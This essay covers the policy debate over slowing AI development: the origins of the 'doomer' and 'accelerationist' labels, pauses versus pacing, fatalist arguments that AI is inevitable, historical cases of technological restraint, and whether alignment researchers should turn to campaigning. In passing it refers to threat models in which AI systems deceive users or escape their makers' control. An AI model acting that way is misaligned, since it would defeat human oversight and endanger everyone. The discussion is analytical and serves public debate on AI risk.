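# Doomers, accelerationists and the effort to buy time for AI safety research

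## What the two labels mean and what buying time requires

Before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, a small research community had worried for nearly two decades that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. Specialists call this existential risk, and it has since become a matter of general politics. Some of the people who take it seriously want to slow AI down until alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, has caught up. Others think the risk is negligible, or that delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented, and want companies to build AI as fast as they can. Journalists often present this as a fight between "doomers" and "accelerationists". Whether that framing helps or hurts the people who want to slow down is partly an empirical question, but it is hard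 to test because people use both labels loosely and "slowing down" can mean several different things.

### Where the labels came from

The word "doomer" is older than the AI debate. By 2008, people on internet forums about peak oil were using it for those who expected society to collapse once oil production peaked and began to decline. In 2018, users of the anonymous message board 4chan gave the name to a cartoon of a man in his twenties, with a dark beanie and a cigarette, who had stopped trying. About a year later, people arguing about climate change began using it for those who thought it was too late to avert disaster. By the time the word became common in discussions of AI, it strongly suggested giving up.

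It is unclear who first applied "doomer" to AI. The word probably spread there partly through "P(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. That term seems to go back to a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum where people worried about AI gathered early, and it became widely known in 2023. When the podcast Moment of Zen debated the founders of effective accelerationism, who were still anonymous, the episode already had a chapter on "Doomerism".

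AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* separates three views that can earn someone the label. The mildest is that extinction from AI is plausible enough to be worth some sacrifice to prevent, which many AI researchers and several heads of AI companies believe. The second, held by the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky among others, is that extinction is highly probable but still worth fighting. The third is that extinction is coming and there is no point in trying to stop it. This fatalism is close to what "doomer" means in climate arguments, but few people hold it about AI. Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, has proposed several terms to replace the label, none of which has caught on. Some mark bands of P(doom), from "fractionalists" below 2% through "AGI-wary" (2 to 20%) and "AGI-alarmed" (20 to 80%) to "AGI-grim" above 80%. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people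 in all areas.) Others describe what people want done about the risk, since someone at 10% might favour a halt and someone at 60% might think a halt hopeless.

Insiders also disagree about what "doomer" means. The Effective Altruism Forum post *some reasons to not say doomer* recounts how its writer, having assumed that the word meant a P(doom) above 80% or so, asked a few people at a party and got several different definitions. Hardly anyone calls themselves a doomer. In TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism*, Spencer Kaplan, a Yale anthropologist who studies the AI safety community, reported never having heard a member do so. Some people who still use the word say that the obvious alternative, "AI safety", is inaccurate because it now refers to a different group with a different political programme.

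In an earlier form of accelerationism, the British philosopher Nick Land described capitalism as an autonomous force that remakes society, and he wanted it to go faster. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, borrowed from Land but began on Twitter in May 2022, with an announcement by a pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos, whom Forbes later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* explains that the name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and had made AI risk one of its main causes. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), the transcript of an online conversation, Jezos recalled that the founders had bonded over "ripping on EAs and AI safety". E/acc had therefore organised itself around its opposition to the other side, and journalists did not have to invent the conflict.

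That July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) gave the movement a theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Following the physicist Jeremy England, they argue that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture free energy and turn it into entropy. Life is good at this because it copies itself. Intelligence is better because it finds patterns that lead to resources, and markets do the same for a whole civilisation by moving resources to whoever uses them well. Regulators, they argue, work from crude models of a chaotic system and suppress the variety that adaptation needs. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that governments should leave the process alone and everyone else should help it toward a "technocapital singularity", even if intelligence has to leave the human body to get there. A reader who commented under *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a cancer because the universe wants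 the patient's nutrients back in the soil. The objection seems right to the extent that the argument rests on the "will of the universe", because even if England is correct about the tendency, that doesn't show what anyone should want. The objection doesn't affect the argument about regulators, which doesn't depend on thermodynamics.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought the movement a much larger audience with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), which kept the conclusion but dropped most of the physics. He endorsed accelerationism by name and put Jezos and bayeslord at the top of a list of "patron saints", but his case was mostly economic. He argued that technology is the only lasting source of growth, and that slowing AI kills people because AI could prevent deaths from disease and car crashes. He called such deaths "a form of murder", a line that Fortune (2023)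 highlighted the same day. He also claimed that a "demoralization campaign" against technology has gone on for sixty years under names that include "existential risk", which he listed first, sustainability and tech ethics.

Accelerationists differ among themselves about as much as doomers do. Kaplan understands the e/acc position to be that even human extinction would be good if it advanced intelligence, whereas Andreessen insists that the machines work for us. The founders of e/acc do not object to alignment research itself. The New Atlantis reports that Bayeslord has called it valuable "reliability engineering" and complained about people who claim otherwise. But both the founders and Andreessen reject letting fear of AI determine the pace of its development.

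### Stopping, pausing, pacing

Someone who fears that a rival will build a machine that takes over the world can try to build a safe one first, or can try to stop anyone from building one, at least while it remains unclear how dangerous it would be. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that the second response was obvious enough to deserve consideration, and it has since become a much more common goal among people who worry about AI. The reasons for wanting time are political as well as technical. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares governments in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a day to say hello. Within four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, including Anthropic. Even someone who expects researchers to solve alignment might want legislators to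 have more than four years to respond to changes that large.

Four different proposals go under the heading of slowing down.

A permanent stop would mean that nobody ever builds AI beyond some level. Fewer people want this than the word "doomer" suggests. Yudkowsky and others with very high estimates of P(doom) typically want a pause until researchers solve alignment. That is a demanding condition, and if researchers never meet it, the pause would be permanent.

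A pause stops the training of more capable systems for a set period or until certain conditions are met. The open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months.

Pacing slows improvement without stopping it. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, replying to Grace, suggested defining "slowing down AI" as reducing the rate at which the world's peak or average AI capabilities improve, whether or not anyone deploys them. By that definition, a company that finishes a model but doesn't release it to the public has not slowed down. Brundage also thought several of the measures Grace had grouped together were not really about slowing.

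The last proposal changes how companies build AI, but not when. A company might hire more safety researchers, tighten its security, or test one model for longer while the next is in training. Nothing in bayeslord's position rules this out.

Suppose a company is 24 months away from a system that could do AI research on its own. If it pauses for six months and then resumes at its old speed, it gets there in month 30. If it works at three quarters of its old speed throughout, it gets there in month 32 (24 divided by 0.75), so a modest slowdown can buy more time than a full pause if it starts early and lasts. If the company doubles its safety staff and changes nothing else, it still gets there in month 24, possibly with more safety research done. The pause would probably delay the system by less than six months, because chips and ideas would keep improving in the meantime and the company might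 partly catch up afterwards. If a competitor is a month behind and does not slow down, the world gains only about a month from either delay.

### Content, tone and camps

People who complain about "doomer framing" may be objecting to any of three choices about what to stress in the dispute. The first is the content of the warning, which is about extinction rather than lost jobs or biased hiring software. The second is its tone, which can be hopeless or hopeful. The third is sorting the speakers into two camps, which a journalist can do without endorsing anyone's warning.

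Amodei's treatment in 2026 shows how far these can come apart. In January SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on a long essay in which he criticised "doomerism" for language that reminded him of religion or science fiction, and in which he also wrote that real danger was considerably closer than it had been in 2023. So he kept the content and objected to the tone. In that essay Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, faulted accelerationists and safety advocates alike for failing to give people something inspiring to fight for, and he stated his own belief that humanity would prevail. Eight months later eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), an explainer from the news agency AFP, presented him as the leading doomer inside the industry. That piece did at least allow for a cautious middle, where it put Google and Microsoft. Prospect had given a purer version of the two-camp telling after OpenAI's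 board briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023: board members who feared the destruction of humanity on one side, accelerationists on the other. (The columnist's own view was that both sides were neglecting harms closer to hand.)

Keeping the three apart matters when reading the evidence. If a hopeless message puts people off, that is a reason to change the tone, but it doesn't settle whether to mention extinction. The post *some reasons to not say doomer* argues against the camps themselves, because a label turns a belief based on present evidence into part of someone's identity, and people reason badly about anything that is part of their identity. That is plausible, though the post offers no measurements. The camps might also help, since a fight between two sides is easy to report and shows sympathetic readers whom to join.

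### From a warning to research time

For a public warning about AI to buy time, a series of things has to happen:

1. Someone hears it.
2. They believe it.
3. They rank it high among the things they care about. Pollsters call this salience, and it is distinct from belief: a person can agree that AI might end the world and still vote on rents.
4. They press a government or a company to act.
5. The company slows down, because a law requires it or because its leaders choose to.
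6. Researchers use the extra time for safety work.

A company can slow down without any public pressure if its chief executive believes the warnings. But belief can also work against buying time, by leading people to start another company at the frontier. OpenAI's first backers set it up partly because they feared what would happen if Google controlled the technology, and Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic because he thought it took the dangers too lightly. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* makes a related complaint, that alarm about AI's immense power doubles as OpenAI's sales pitch. Public pressure can also come from what accelerationists say. In a March 2023 conversation recounted in The New Atlantis, the musician Grimes told e/acc's founders that their rhetoric was frightening people into agitating for regulation.

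Extra time may not lead to progress on safety. A company could spend a six-month pause preparing its next training run. Some people who know the field also think safety work lacks good ideas and people to carry them out more than it lacks time. If they are right, a month of delay helps less than it might seem to.

Because each step depends on the one before, a gain at one step can disappear at the next. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people read a calm warning, 300 believe it, and one in ten of those writes to their representative, for a total of 30 letters. A grimmer version convinces 400 but leaves so many of them feeling helpless that only one in twenty writes, for a total of 20. A researcher who measured only belief would recommend the grimmer version, even though it produces fewer letters.

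No single kind of evidence covers the whole series. Experiments that compare people's reactions to different messages can test belief and perhaps stated willingness to act, typically right after people read the messages. Polls can track belief and salience across a country but seldom show what caused them. Surveys of AI researchers measure belief among people who could slow the work down themselves. Observing the debate shows which words people hear and from whom. The evidence on pressure and actual slowing is mainly the record of 2023 to 2026, when many causes acted at once. The value of the time gained depends on how alignment research works, which none of these methods can settle.

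The two-camp framing helps people who want delay if it leads to more months of safety research before dangerous capabilities arrive than the same warnings would have produced without the camps. It hurts them if it leads to fewer, including by speeding companies up. The comparison is with other ways of describing the dispute, since silence is not a realistic alternative. Most of the available evidence covers only one or two of the steps between the framing and any delay, so it can establish help or harm only at those steps. This definition of help also takes the goal of delay as given, whereas Andreessen would count every month gained as a month of preventable deaths.

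## The argument that AI cannot be stopped and should be enjoyed

Some people decline to work for delay because they think nobody can achieve it. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Someone will build dangerous AI whatever anyone else does.
2. So effort to prevent it changes nothing.
3. Effort that changes nothing is not worth its cost.
4. So people should stop fighting AI and enjoy it while they can.

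Few people write the argument out in full, but its parts are easy to find. Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes an e/acc manifesto's claim that the engine of technology and capital "cannot be stopped". In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Barriers that people put in its way "only delay the inevitable", by which the three authors mean the automation of all human work. They conclude that "we should be glad". They write for Mechanize, a company that aims to bring about that automation.

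Elon Musk expressed the attitude behind the argument's last step, that AI should be enjoyed, while demonstrating Grok 4, a chatbot from his company xAI, in July 2025. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports that Musk thought AI would most likely be good for humanity but had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would be bad: "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

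None of these people makes the whole argument, which starts from danger and ends in enjoyment. Musk runs a company that competes to build the technology, so he presumably thinks effort makes some difference to it. Barnett and colleagues welcome automation because they expect it to bring medical cures and enormous wealth, and they would want it even if people could prevent it. The full argument is probably more common in conversation than in print.

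### The sick man and the doctor

Greek philosophers called an argument of the same form the Idle Argument, because anyone who followed it would do nothing. Cicero's dialogue *De Fato* applies it to a sick man. According to the argument, whether he will recover is already fated, and calling a doctor won't change that, so there is no point in calling one.

Critics aimed this argument at the Stoics, who believed that earlier causes determine everything that happens. But Bailly points out in *Brennan Chapter 16*, a set of university course notes, that the argument applies to just about any future event, so it would rule out eating as well as medicine. Cicero adds that it doesn't need fate, because it can start from the idea that "you will recover" has always been either true or false. So a forecast can be correct without giving anyone a reason to do nothing.

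Ferreira (2012), in *Is Diogenianus (apud Eus., Praep. Ev. VI 8) a Source*, shows that the words "whether or not" mean something different in each half of the argument. For the man who will recover, they mean that he could have managed without the doctor. For the man who won't, they mean that the doctor would not have been enough. Neither claim follows just from whether he recovers. Suppose that 80 of every 100 patients who call a doctor recover, compared with 30 of every 100 similar patients who don't call one. Even if fate settled every case in advance, at least 50 of the 80 recovered because they called.

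Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, made this point by saying that fate often settles an outcome together with the actions that produce it. If Laius is to have a son, it makes no sense to add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman". If Milo is to wrestle at Olympia, he will need an opponent. Calling the doctor is as much a part of the sick man's fate as recovering. Ferreira translates another of Chrysippus's examples, in which someone predicts that the boxer Hegesarchus will leave the ring without a scratch. It would be absurd for Hegesarchus to fight with his arms down because of the prediction, since it was based on how well he guards himself. Similarly, researchers and governments can't cite a forecast that AI will turn out fine as a reason to stop working on safety if the forecast is based on their working hard at it.

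Chrysippus accepted that some outcomes, such as the day of Socrates' death, are fixed whatever anyone does. The historian of philosophy Susanne Bobzien objects that, on one reading, this revives the fatalist's argument, since the sick man can say that his own death may be one of those outcomes. To avoid this problem, Ferreira attributes the difference between fixed outcomes and others to how precisely they are described. "Someone will eventually build AI that outperforms people at everything" is vague enough that it could come true whatever anyone does. But whether "a company finishes such a system in 2029, before researchers can tell whether it is deceiving them" depends on engineers, money, chips and laws.

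Chrysippus's reply doesn't refute the AI argument, though, because that argument doesn't need to mention fate. It can rest on the claim that if one company or country refuses to build the technology, another will. A closer comparison than the sick man is a villager who learns that several neighbours are each about to poison the well. Talking one of them out of it would not save the well. Whether effort is useless then depends on how many neighbours there are, what they want, and whether anyone can restrain them all at once.

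Fatalism is less reasonable about AI than about illness for two other reasons. If every villager believes that talking is useless, nobody talks and the belief comes true, whereas a patient's pessimism about medicine does not make doctors worse at treating other people. The timing of AI also matters, even if it cannot be stopped. A patient with an incurable disease may still pay a doctor for two more years of life, especially if someone might find a cure in the meantime.

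### Inevitable by when?

*On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026) argues against the belief that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, is bound to come. The programmer Fernando Borretti starts from the belief's lack of a date, pointing out that almost everything is inevitable on a long enough timescale, including human extinction. He says people then slide from "this will happen eventually" to "so we may as well do it today", which he compares to reasoning that since I am going to die someday, it might as well be now. He proposes saying "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. Others can at least check a claim that superintelligence is 10-inevitable.

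Borretti thinks the claim is false for small values of n because so few people can do the work. He counts in effect two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, and says each small advance costs them hundreds of billions of dollars. The same few researchers keep moving between the same employers, and only the United States and China are in the race. He asks how something inevitable could be so centralised, and suggests that the spread of nuclear weapons would have been much easier to call inevitable when Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted them.

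Adding Google would make it three companies, which barely weakens the point. A bigger problem is that this concentration may not last. In *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (The Guardian, 2025), the journalist Garrison Lovely describes how governments could use it. They could make cloud providers halt training runs that break the rules, and apply those rules only to developers who can spend more than $100 million on a single run. Suppose the cost of reaching any given level of capability halves every year (an invented rate). A model that costs $1 billion today would fall below that threshold in about three years and four months. The government could lower the threshold, but it would then have to watch many more developers. Borretti's argument therefore strongly supports the view that a few governments could slow frontier AI development soon, but gives much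 weaker support to his actual goal, that nobody ever builds superintelligence.

### Money, China and history

Believers in inevitability expect the date to be near and hard to move, and their most substantial reason is economic. Barnett and colleagues argue that people discover technologies more than they choose them, and do so soon after the discovery becomes possible. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on different continents and without knowing of each other. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first existed in about 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. They expect the incentive to adopt AI to be stronger than for any earlier technology, because machines could in principle do every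 job, and a country that refused them would fall far behind.

These cases are good evidence that single inventors are replaceable, but they tell us less about what happens when a whole field holds back, since Hall and Héroult were both working on the problem. Technologies can also go unused long after they become possible. In *Technocalvinism*, a point-by-point reply to Mechanize, Workshop Labs co-founder Luke Drago notes that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never on carts, even though they built wide paved roads. Lovely claims that the computing power for GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, existed more than a decade before anyone thought it worth using that way. Even the two years before GPT-4 would be a long time to someone campaigning for a six-month pause.

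Borretti has two replies to the economic argument. First, he says that the wealth would not go to humans, because they would lose control of the machines that produced it. This will persuade only people who already share his fear, and the investors don't. Second, he says that rich societies often turn down profitable things, such as nuclear power and new housing, and that a country able to regulate house-building to a standstill can also regulate AI. But an AI company might move abroad, whereas houses have to be built where people want to live, so regulating AI works best if several countries act together.

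A common claim is that if the West doesn't build superintelligence, China will. Borretti answers that if Westerners can understand why it would be a catastrophe, so can the Chinese government, which has no more wish to die than anyone else. Whether that is enough to prevent a race depends on how dangerous each side thinks the technology is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values a world where neither side builds superintelligence at 100, being the only one to have a safe superintelligence at 150, and extinction at 0. If it puts the chance of extinction at 10%, building alone is worth 135 to it, and it will be tempted to cheat on any agreement. If it puts the chance above one in three, it would rather keep the agreement as long as the other side does. At 50%, for example, building alone is worth only 75. Even a frightened government would race if it believed that its rival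 was secretly racing, so the two sides also need a way to check on each other.

The least convincing argument is that history or nature requires superintelligence. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the founders of e/acc profess "faith" in the process of adaptation they want to speed up. Borretti replies that the trends people cite would fit several incompatible futures, such as one in which humans upload their minds and one in which machines replace them. Such trends can't show that any one of these futures is destined. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, adds that technological determinists assume humanity will always be as bad at acting together as it is now, although it may be getting better at this. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes over AI's future are fundamentally disagreements about how technology has changed in the past, which suggests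 looking at past cases.

Barnett and colleagues claim that money and rivalry make people's decisions about AI predictable. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, gives a common reply when she tells Carnegie Council that AI is not inevitable because it reflects deliberate human decisions. This does not rebut Barnett and colleagues, who can agree that people make the decisions.

### Technologies that people slowed or gave up

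Lovely's Guardian essay collects cases where restraint worked, and Barnett and colleagues collect cases where it failed. They both claim nuclear weapons.

| Technology | What happened | What made restraint easier or harder |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1970s | Biologists banned some experiments, then resumed them under rules | A small profession could agree among itself |
| Human cloning | Nobody has cloned a person, though the technique has existed for over a decade | Any competitive advantage would take decades to appear |
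| Nuclear power | Heavy regulation and some outright bans held it back | Coal, gas and hydropower could replace it |
| CFCs | The Montreal Protocol banned them and the ozone layer began to heal | Industry had substitutes |
| Nuclear weapons | Governments abandoned most of about three dozen programmes, but several built bombs | Bombs have no substitute, but making them takes large facilities |
| Printing, 15th and 16th centuries | Catholic monarchs censored and licensed printers but could not contain Protestantism | Presses were small and numerous |
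| Industrial machinery, early 19th century | Britain banned exports, and smugglers took the designs abroad | One person could carry a design |
| Strong encryption, 1990s | US controls collapsed within five years | Software costs nothing to copy |

Advocates on each side picked these cases to make a point, so the table doesn't show how often restraint succeeds. The cases do suggest what restraint depends on. It lasted where a substitute existed, where the benefits were slow to arrive, or where the equipment was hard to hide, and it failed where one person could carry the technology over a border. Frontier AI has features of both groups. Training a model takes huge data centres and chips from very few suppliers, but a finished model is a file that one person could carry. Controlling training would therefore resemble controlling bomb-making, while controlling a leaked model would resemble trying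 to contain encryption.

Barnett and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that restraint fails when a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. Drago calls this rule unfalsifiable, because anyone can say afterwards that a technology people gave up must not have been decisive. That seems a little unfair, because an observer could have predicted that cloning would bring advantages slowly and nuclear bombs would bring them at once. But if the rule is right about bombs, it is right only about whether some countries would have them. Governments still kept the number of nuclear powers far below what many analysts feared in the 1960s, and cut the world's stockpile to under a fifth of its 1986 peak.

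The nuclear precedent is less comforting for AI than Lovely makes it sound. Non-proliferation treaties limit who has a weapon after someone has invented it, but if the danger is a system that escapes its makers' control, one builder may be enough. The invention of the bomb is more relevant. Lovely quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who doubts that anyone can say when, or even if, a bomb would have appeared had the United States not built one during the Second World War. On that view, a mistaken belief that Germany was ahead brought the bomb about much sooner.

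Some of the cases also involve public campaigns. Ronald Reagan opposed disarmament until the Nuclear Freeze movement drew millions of supporters, and in 1983 he told his secretary of state that he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The Sierra Club's Beyond Coal campaign helped close more than a third of US coal plants in its first five years, although cheap gas was also pushing coal out of the market. It is hard to say how much the campaigners contributed in either case, but both cases count against the view that campaigning against something valuable never achieves anything.

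### Why delay survives the argument

Even if someone will certainly build superintelligence by 2100, it could arrive in 2029 or in 2031, and that difference matters to people who want to buy time for safety research. Their work would be pointless only if nobody could delay AI, and that doesn't follow from the claim that nobody can stop it for ever.

People who argue that AI cannot be stopped mostly grant that it can be slowed. Barnett and colleagues write that we may be able to delay or regulate a powerful technology, and that only giving it up entirely seems beyond us. *Notes* complains that over-regulation "slows down progress", which it could not do if the pace were fixed. Andreessen also assumes that someone can slow AI when he claims that slowing it kills people.

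Mechanize ends its essay by inviting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable". Drago calls this hypocritical and compares Mechanize to Marx, who called the revolution a law of history but also wrote a pamphlet to help bring it about. He thinks people who truly believed in an inevitable cause would feel no need to work for it. This is the Idle Argument applied to accelerationists, and Chrysippus's answer still holds, because the outcome may be certain only because people like them will work for it. They may also want it sooner, or want to be the ones who profit. A better objection is that if hiring engineers can bring the date forward, losing them can push it back. Drago lists choices that brought it forward, including Google's decision to publish its research on the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT. His estimate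 that such choices brought the date forward by decades is a guess, but they probably did bring it forward.

To defend the argument, a fatalist would have to claim that AI cannot even be delayed, because whenever one developer slows down, another immediately takes its place. That is plausible for a single company with a close rival. If Alexander Graham Bell had given up on the telephone, Elisha Gray, who filed a patent caveat for one on the same day Bell filed his application, could have developed it instead. The claim is much less plausible for a law or agreement that covers all the leading developers, because the nearest substitute would then be a firm some way behind. The fatalist could also accept that AI can be delayed but deny that this would help. That depends on what researchers could do with the extra months, which is a separate question from whether AI is inevitable.

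Believing that AI cannot be stopped can do harm besides making people passive. Borretti thinks an executive who believes it will conclude that the company must build superintelligence first and build it well, and that a national-security official will conclude that the country must win. He also thinks it leads safety researchers to look for a narrow technical path to a good outcome without ever asking whether to prevent superintelligence. He offers no survey of how many people reason this way, but OpenAI was founded on reasoning close to the executive's.

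### Small influence and a pleasant life

The argument is partly right. Most people have very little influence over AI, and many of them would personally lose more by campaigning than they could expect to gain.

Suppose that 100,000 people each give 50 hours to a campaign with one chance in ten of winning a law that slows AI. On average each of them has added one chance in a million. Someone who counts only the benefit to themselves should probably stay at home. Someone who counts everyone's should compare 50 hours with a millionth of what the law is worth to the whole world, and the campaign is worthwhile if the law is worth more than 50 million hours. Spread over eight billion people, that is about 22 seconds each. If slowing AI does any good at all, it could easily be worth that much, and if it does harm, as Andreessen believes, no amount of influence would justify the effort. So "my effort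 is tiny" is a decent argument for a selfish person and a poor one for anybody else. (The average also conceals a lot. An employee at a frontier developer or a legislator's adviser may have thousands of times more influence than a person who signs a petition.)

People can enjoy AI and still campaign to slow it. Someone who gives 50 hours a year to a campaign has plenty of time left to use a chatbot, and Lovely notes that slowing future systems would not require anyone to give up the present ones. Most people who share Musk's wish to be alive to see what happens could still see it if it came two years later. A delay could be fatal for someone with a disease that AI might cure, which is a serious argument for speed. But that argument rests on the benefits of AI and would be just as strong if AI were easy to stop. Lovely suspects that people say "inevitable" to avoid making the case that AI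 is desirable, but Barnett and colleagues make that case openly in their last section.

### Pessimism that ends in the same place

People who dread AI can become as passive as people who welcome it. Someone who is nearly certain that AI will kill everyone may decide that nothing is worth trying. An Atlantic article, *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025), describes prominent doomers moving toward "a sort of fatalism" and quotes Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, as saying "We've run out of time" to put technical safeguards in place. However, Soares was still raising the alarm, which suggests he was not a true fatalist.

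In April 2022, Yudkowsky, who also works at MIRI, addressed the temptation to give up in a post announcing a "Death With Dignity" strategy. Although the title was an April Fool's joke, his pessimism was serious. According to Jeffrey Ladish's summary in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Yudkowsky held that humanity is very likely doomed, that the right thing to do is maximise the log odds of its survival, and that people should do this by thinking of themselves as dying with dignity.

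The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Raising the chance from 0.5% to 1% roughly doubles the odds, from 1:199 to 1:99. Raising it from 20% to 33% also roughly doubles them, from 1:4 to 1:2. The two gains are about equal in log odds, although the first adds half a percentage point of probability and the second about thirteen. Someone who measures progress in log odds therefore always has something to gain, however bad things look. The scale changes whether the work feels worthwhile, but not which action is best when the effects of each are known, because log odds rise whenever probability does.

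Ladish doubted that it would. He was willing to assume the first two claims were true, but he found "dying with dignity" depressing and thought it would make him less likely to help. His alternative comes from card games, where a losing player's outs are the cards that could still win the game, and a sensible player plays as if one of them will turn up. The two approaches might lead to much the same actions. Ladish was reporting his own reaction, and experiments are needed to find out how other people respond to hopeless messages.

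Soares and Yudkowsky answer fatalism by calling for all efforts to build superintelligence to stop, and would go as far as bombing data centres if necessary. In a Vox article, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, Soares puts the odds that superintelligence would kill everyone "above 95 percent", and Yudkowsky puts them at 99.5 percent. Soares objects even to the word "risk". He says people in a car heading for a cliff would shout for someone to stop the car rather than discuss gravity risk.

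Their prediction of extinction is conditional, as the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes clear. Suppose that a campaign cuts the chance that anyone builds superintelligence from 90% to 80%. For someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone with 95% probability, the campaign lowers the chance of extinction by 9.5 percentage points, compared with one point for someone who puts that probability at 10%. Extreme pessimism about the technology is therefore a reason to work harder at stopping it. It becomes a reason to give up only if the pessimist also accepts the accelerationists' claim that nobody can prevent superintelligence from being built.

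MIRI's history fits this. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", as MIRI later recalled. In its April newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to halt frontier development for a very long time. It kept some technical research going but made public communication and policy its top priority. Losing hope in technical research led MIRI to put more effort into communication and policy, which depend on the public taking "above 95 percent" as a reason to halt AI development.

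## What extra months are worth to alignment research

Researchers can share MIRI's priorities and still have hope for technical work. In 2022, three people working on AI safety argued on an online forum that more alignment researchers should work on delaying dangerous AI, because AI capabilities were improving much faster than the ability to make AI safe. Their case is stronger if alignment research is going fairly well, since extra months are then worth more to the people doing it.

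### Four days of delay

A commenter reduced the proposal to a formula. A researcher who expects transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) in n months can do n months of research before it arrives. If the researcher instead campaigns and delays it by m months, p researchers can do m × p extra months of work between them. Campaigning is therefore the better choice if m × p > n.

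With three years left and 300 researchers, a common guess at the time, the threshold for one person is 36 months divided by 300, or 0.12 months, which is under four days. Ten people who leave research to run a campaign together need an expected delay of 1.2 months, and a 20% chance of a six-month delay provides exactly that. If there are 3,000 researchers, a 2% chance is enough.

The threshold is this low because each researcher is a small part of the field. Someone who does a 300th of the work has to lengthen the available time by only a 300th to make up for leaving.

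The formula is a guide for one more person leaving research, though, and it becomes less accurate as more people follow it. If 100 of the 300 researchers left for good, the other 200 would need 18 extra months to make up the lost work. Recruiting campaigners from outside the field avoids this loss. A lawyer who was never going to do alignment research gives up none by joining a campaign, so any delay is a gain on this measure. The formula also assumes that research and campaigning don't affect each other, which the commenter doubted. A researcher who catches a model deceiving its users, for example, has also produced evidence that campaigners can show a legislator.

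### The hundredfold objection

Another participant in the discussion found the proposal intuitively right but calculated that it was wrong. If about 30,000 people are advancing AI capabilities, an average person can shift the date by roughly a 30,000th of 36 months, which is 0.0012 months, or 53 minutes. By this estimate, that is a hundred times too little, so a researcher would have to be a hundred times better at buying time than at research for the switch to make sense.

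One reply was that the 30,000 don't matter because they don't appear in m × p > n. They don't change the threshold, but they do affect how large m is likely to be. Someone else suggested that only about 3,000 people were really pushing the frontier of capabilities, and only about 30 the frontier of alignment. This doesn't weaken the objection, which depends on the ratio between the two groups, because that ratio is still a hundred to one.

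Leverage would reconcile the two calculations. The objection measures the effect of something like persuading one average engineer to quit, and even that assumes the company doesn't hire a replacement. Campaigners mostly want rules that bind every engineer at once. A law that made the leading developers work at nine tenths of their normal speed would turn 36 months into 40, however many people they employed. Ten former researchers would then need a 30% chance of winning such a law. That is a lot to expect of ten people, especially when thousands of others have careers and fortunes that depend on the law failing. But their chances depend on politics, and the ratio of engineers to researchers is little help in estimating them.

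Current headcounts don't settle the question either. By 2025 about 500 people worked on the governance side of AI safety, and perhaps a fifth of them spent their time meeting policymakers and journalists rather than doing research. The number of people doing technical alignment work is less certain. If it has doubled since 2022, to 600, the threshold for a three-year horizon falls to less than two days per person. If the number of people advancing capabilities has also doubled, the hundredfold gap in the objection hasn't changed.

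The horizon may also be much shorter than three years. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, gave a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows it down. That is about 15 months from the essay's date in November 2026, and with 600 researchers the threshold drops to 18 hours. But a shorter horizon leaves less time to win any delay. Jurkovic concludes that most non-technical people in AI safety are working on plans that will pay off too late, and that they should instead try to get a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months by lobbying AI companies or the state of California. A bill that takes two years to pass has an m of zero if superintelligence arrives first.

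### Early months and late months

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a month in 2023 and a month in 2027 are very different, though the formula counts them as equal. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" Models then could not act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if companies spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

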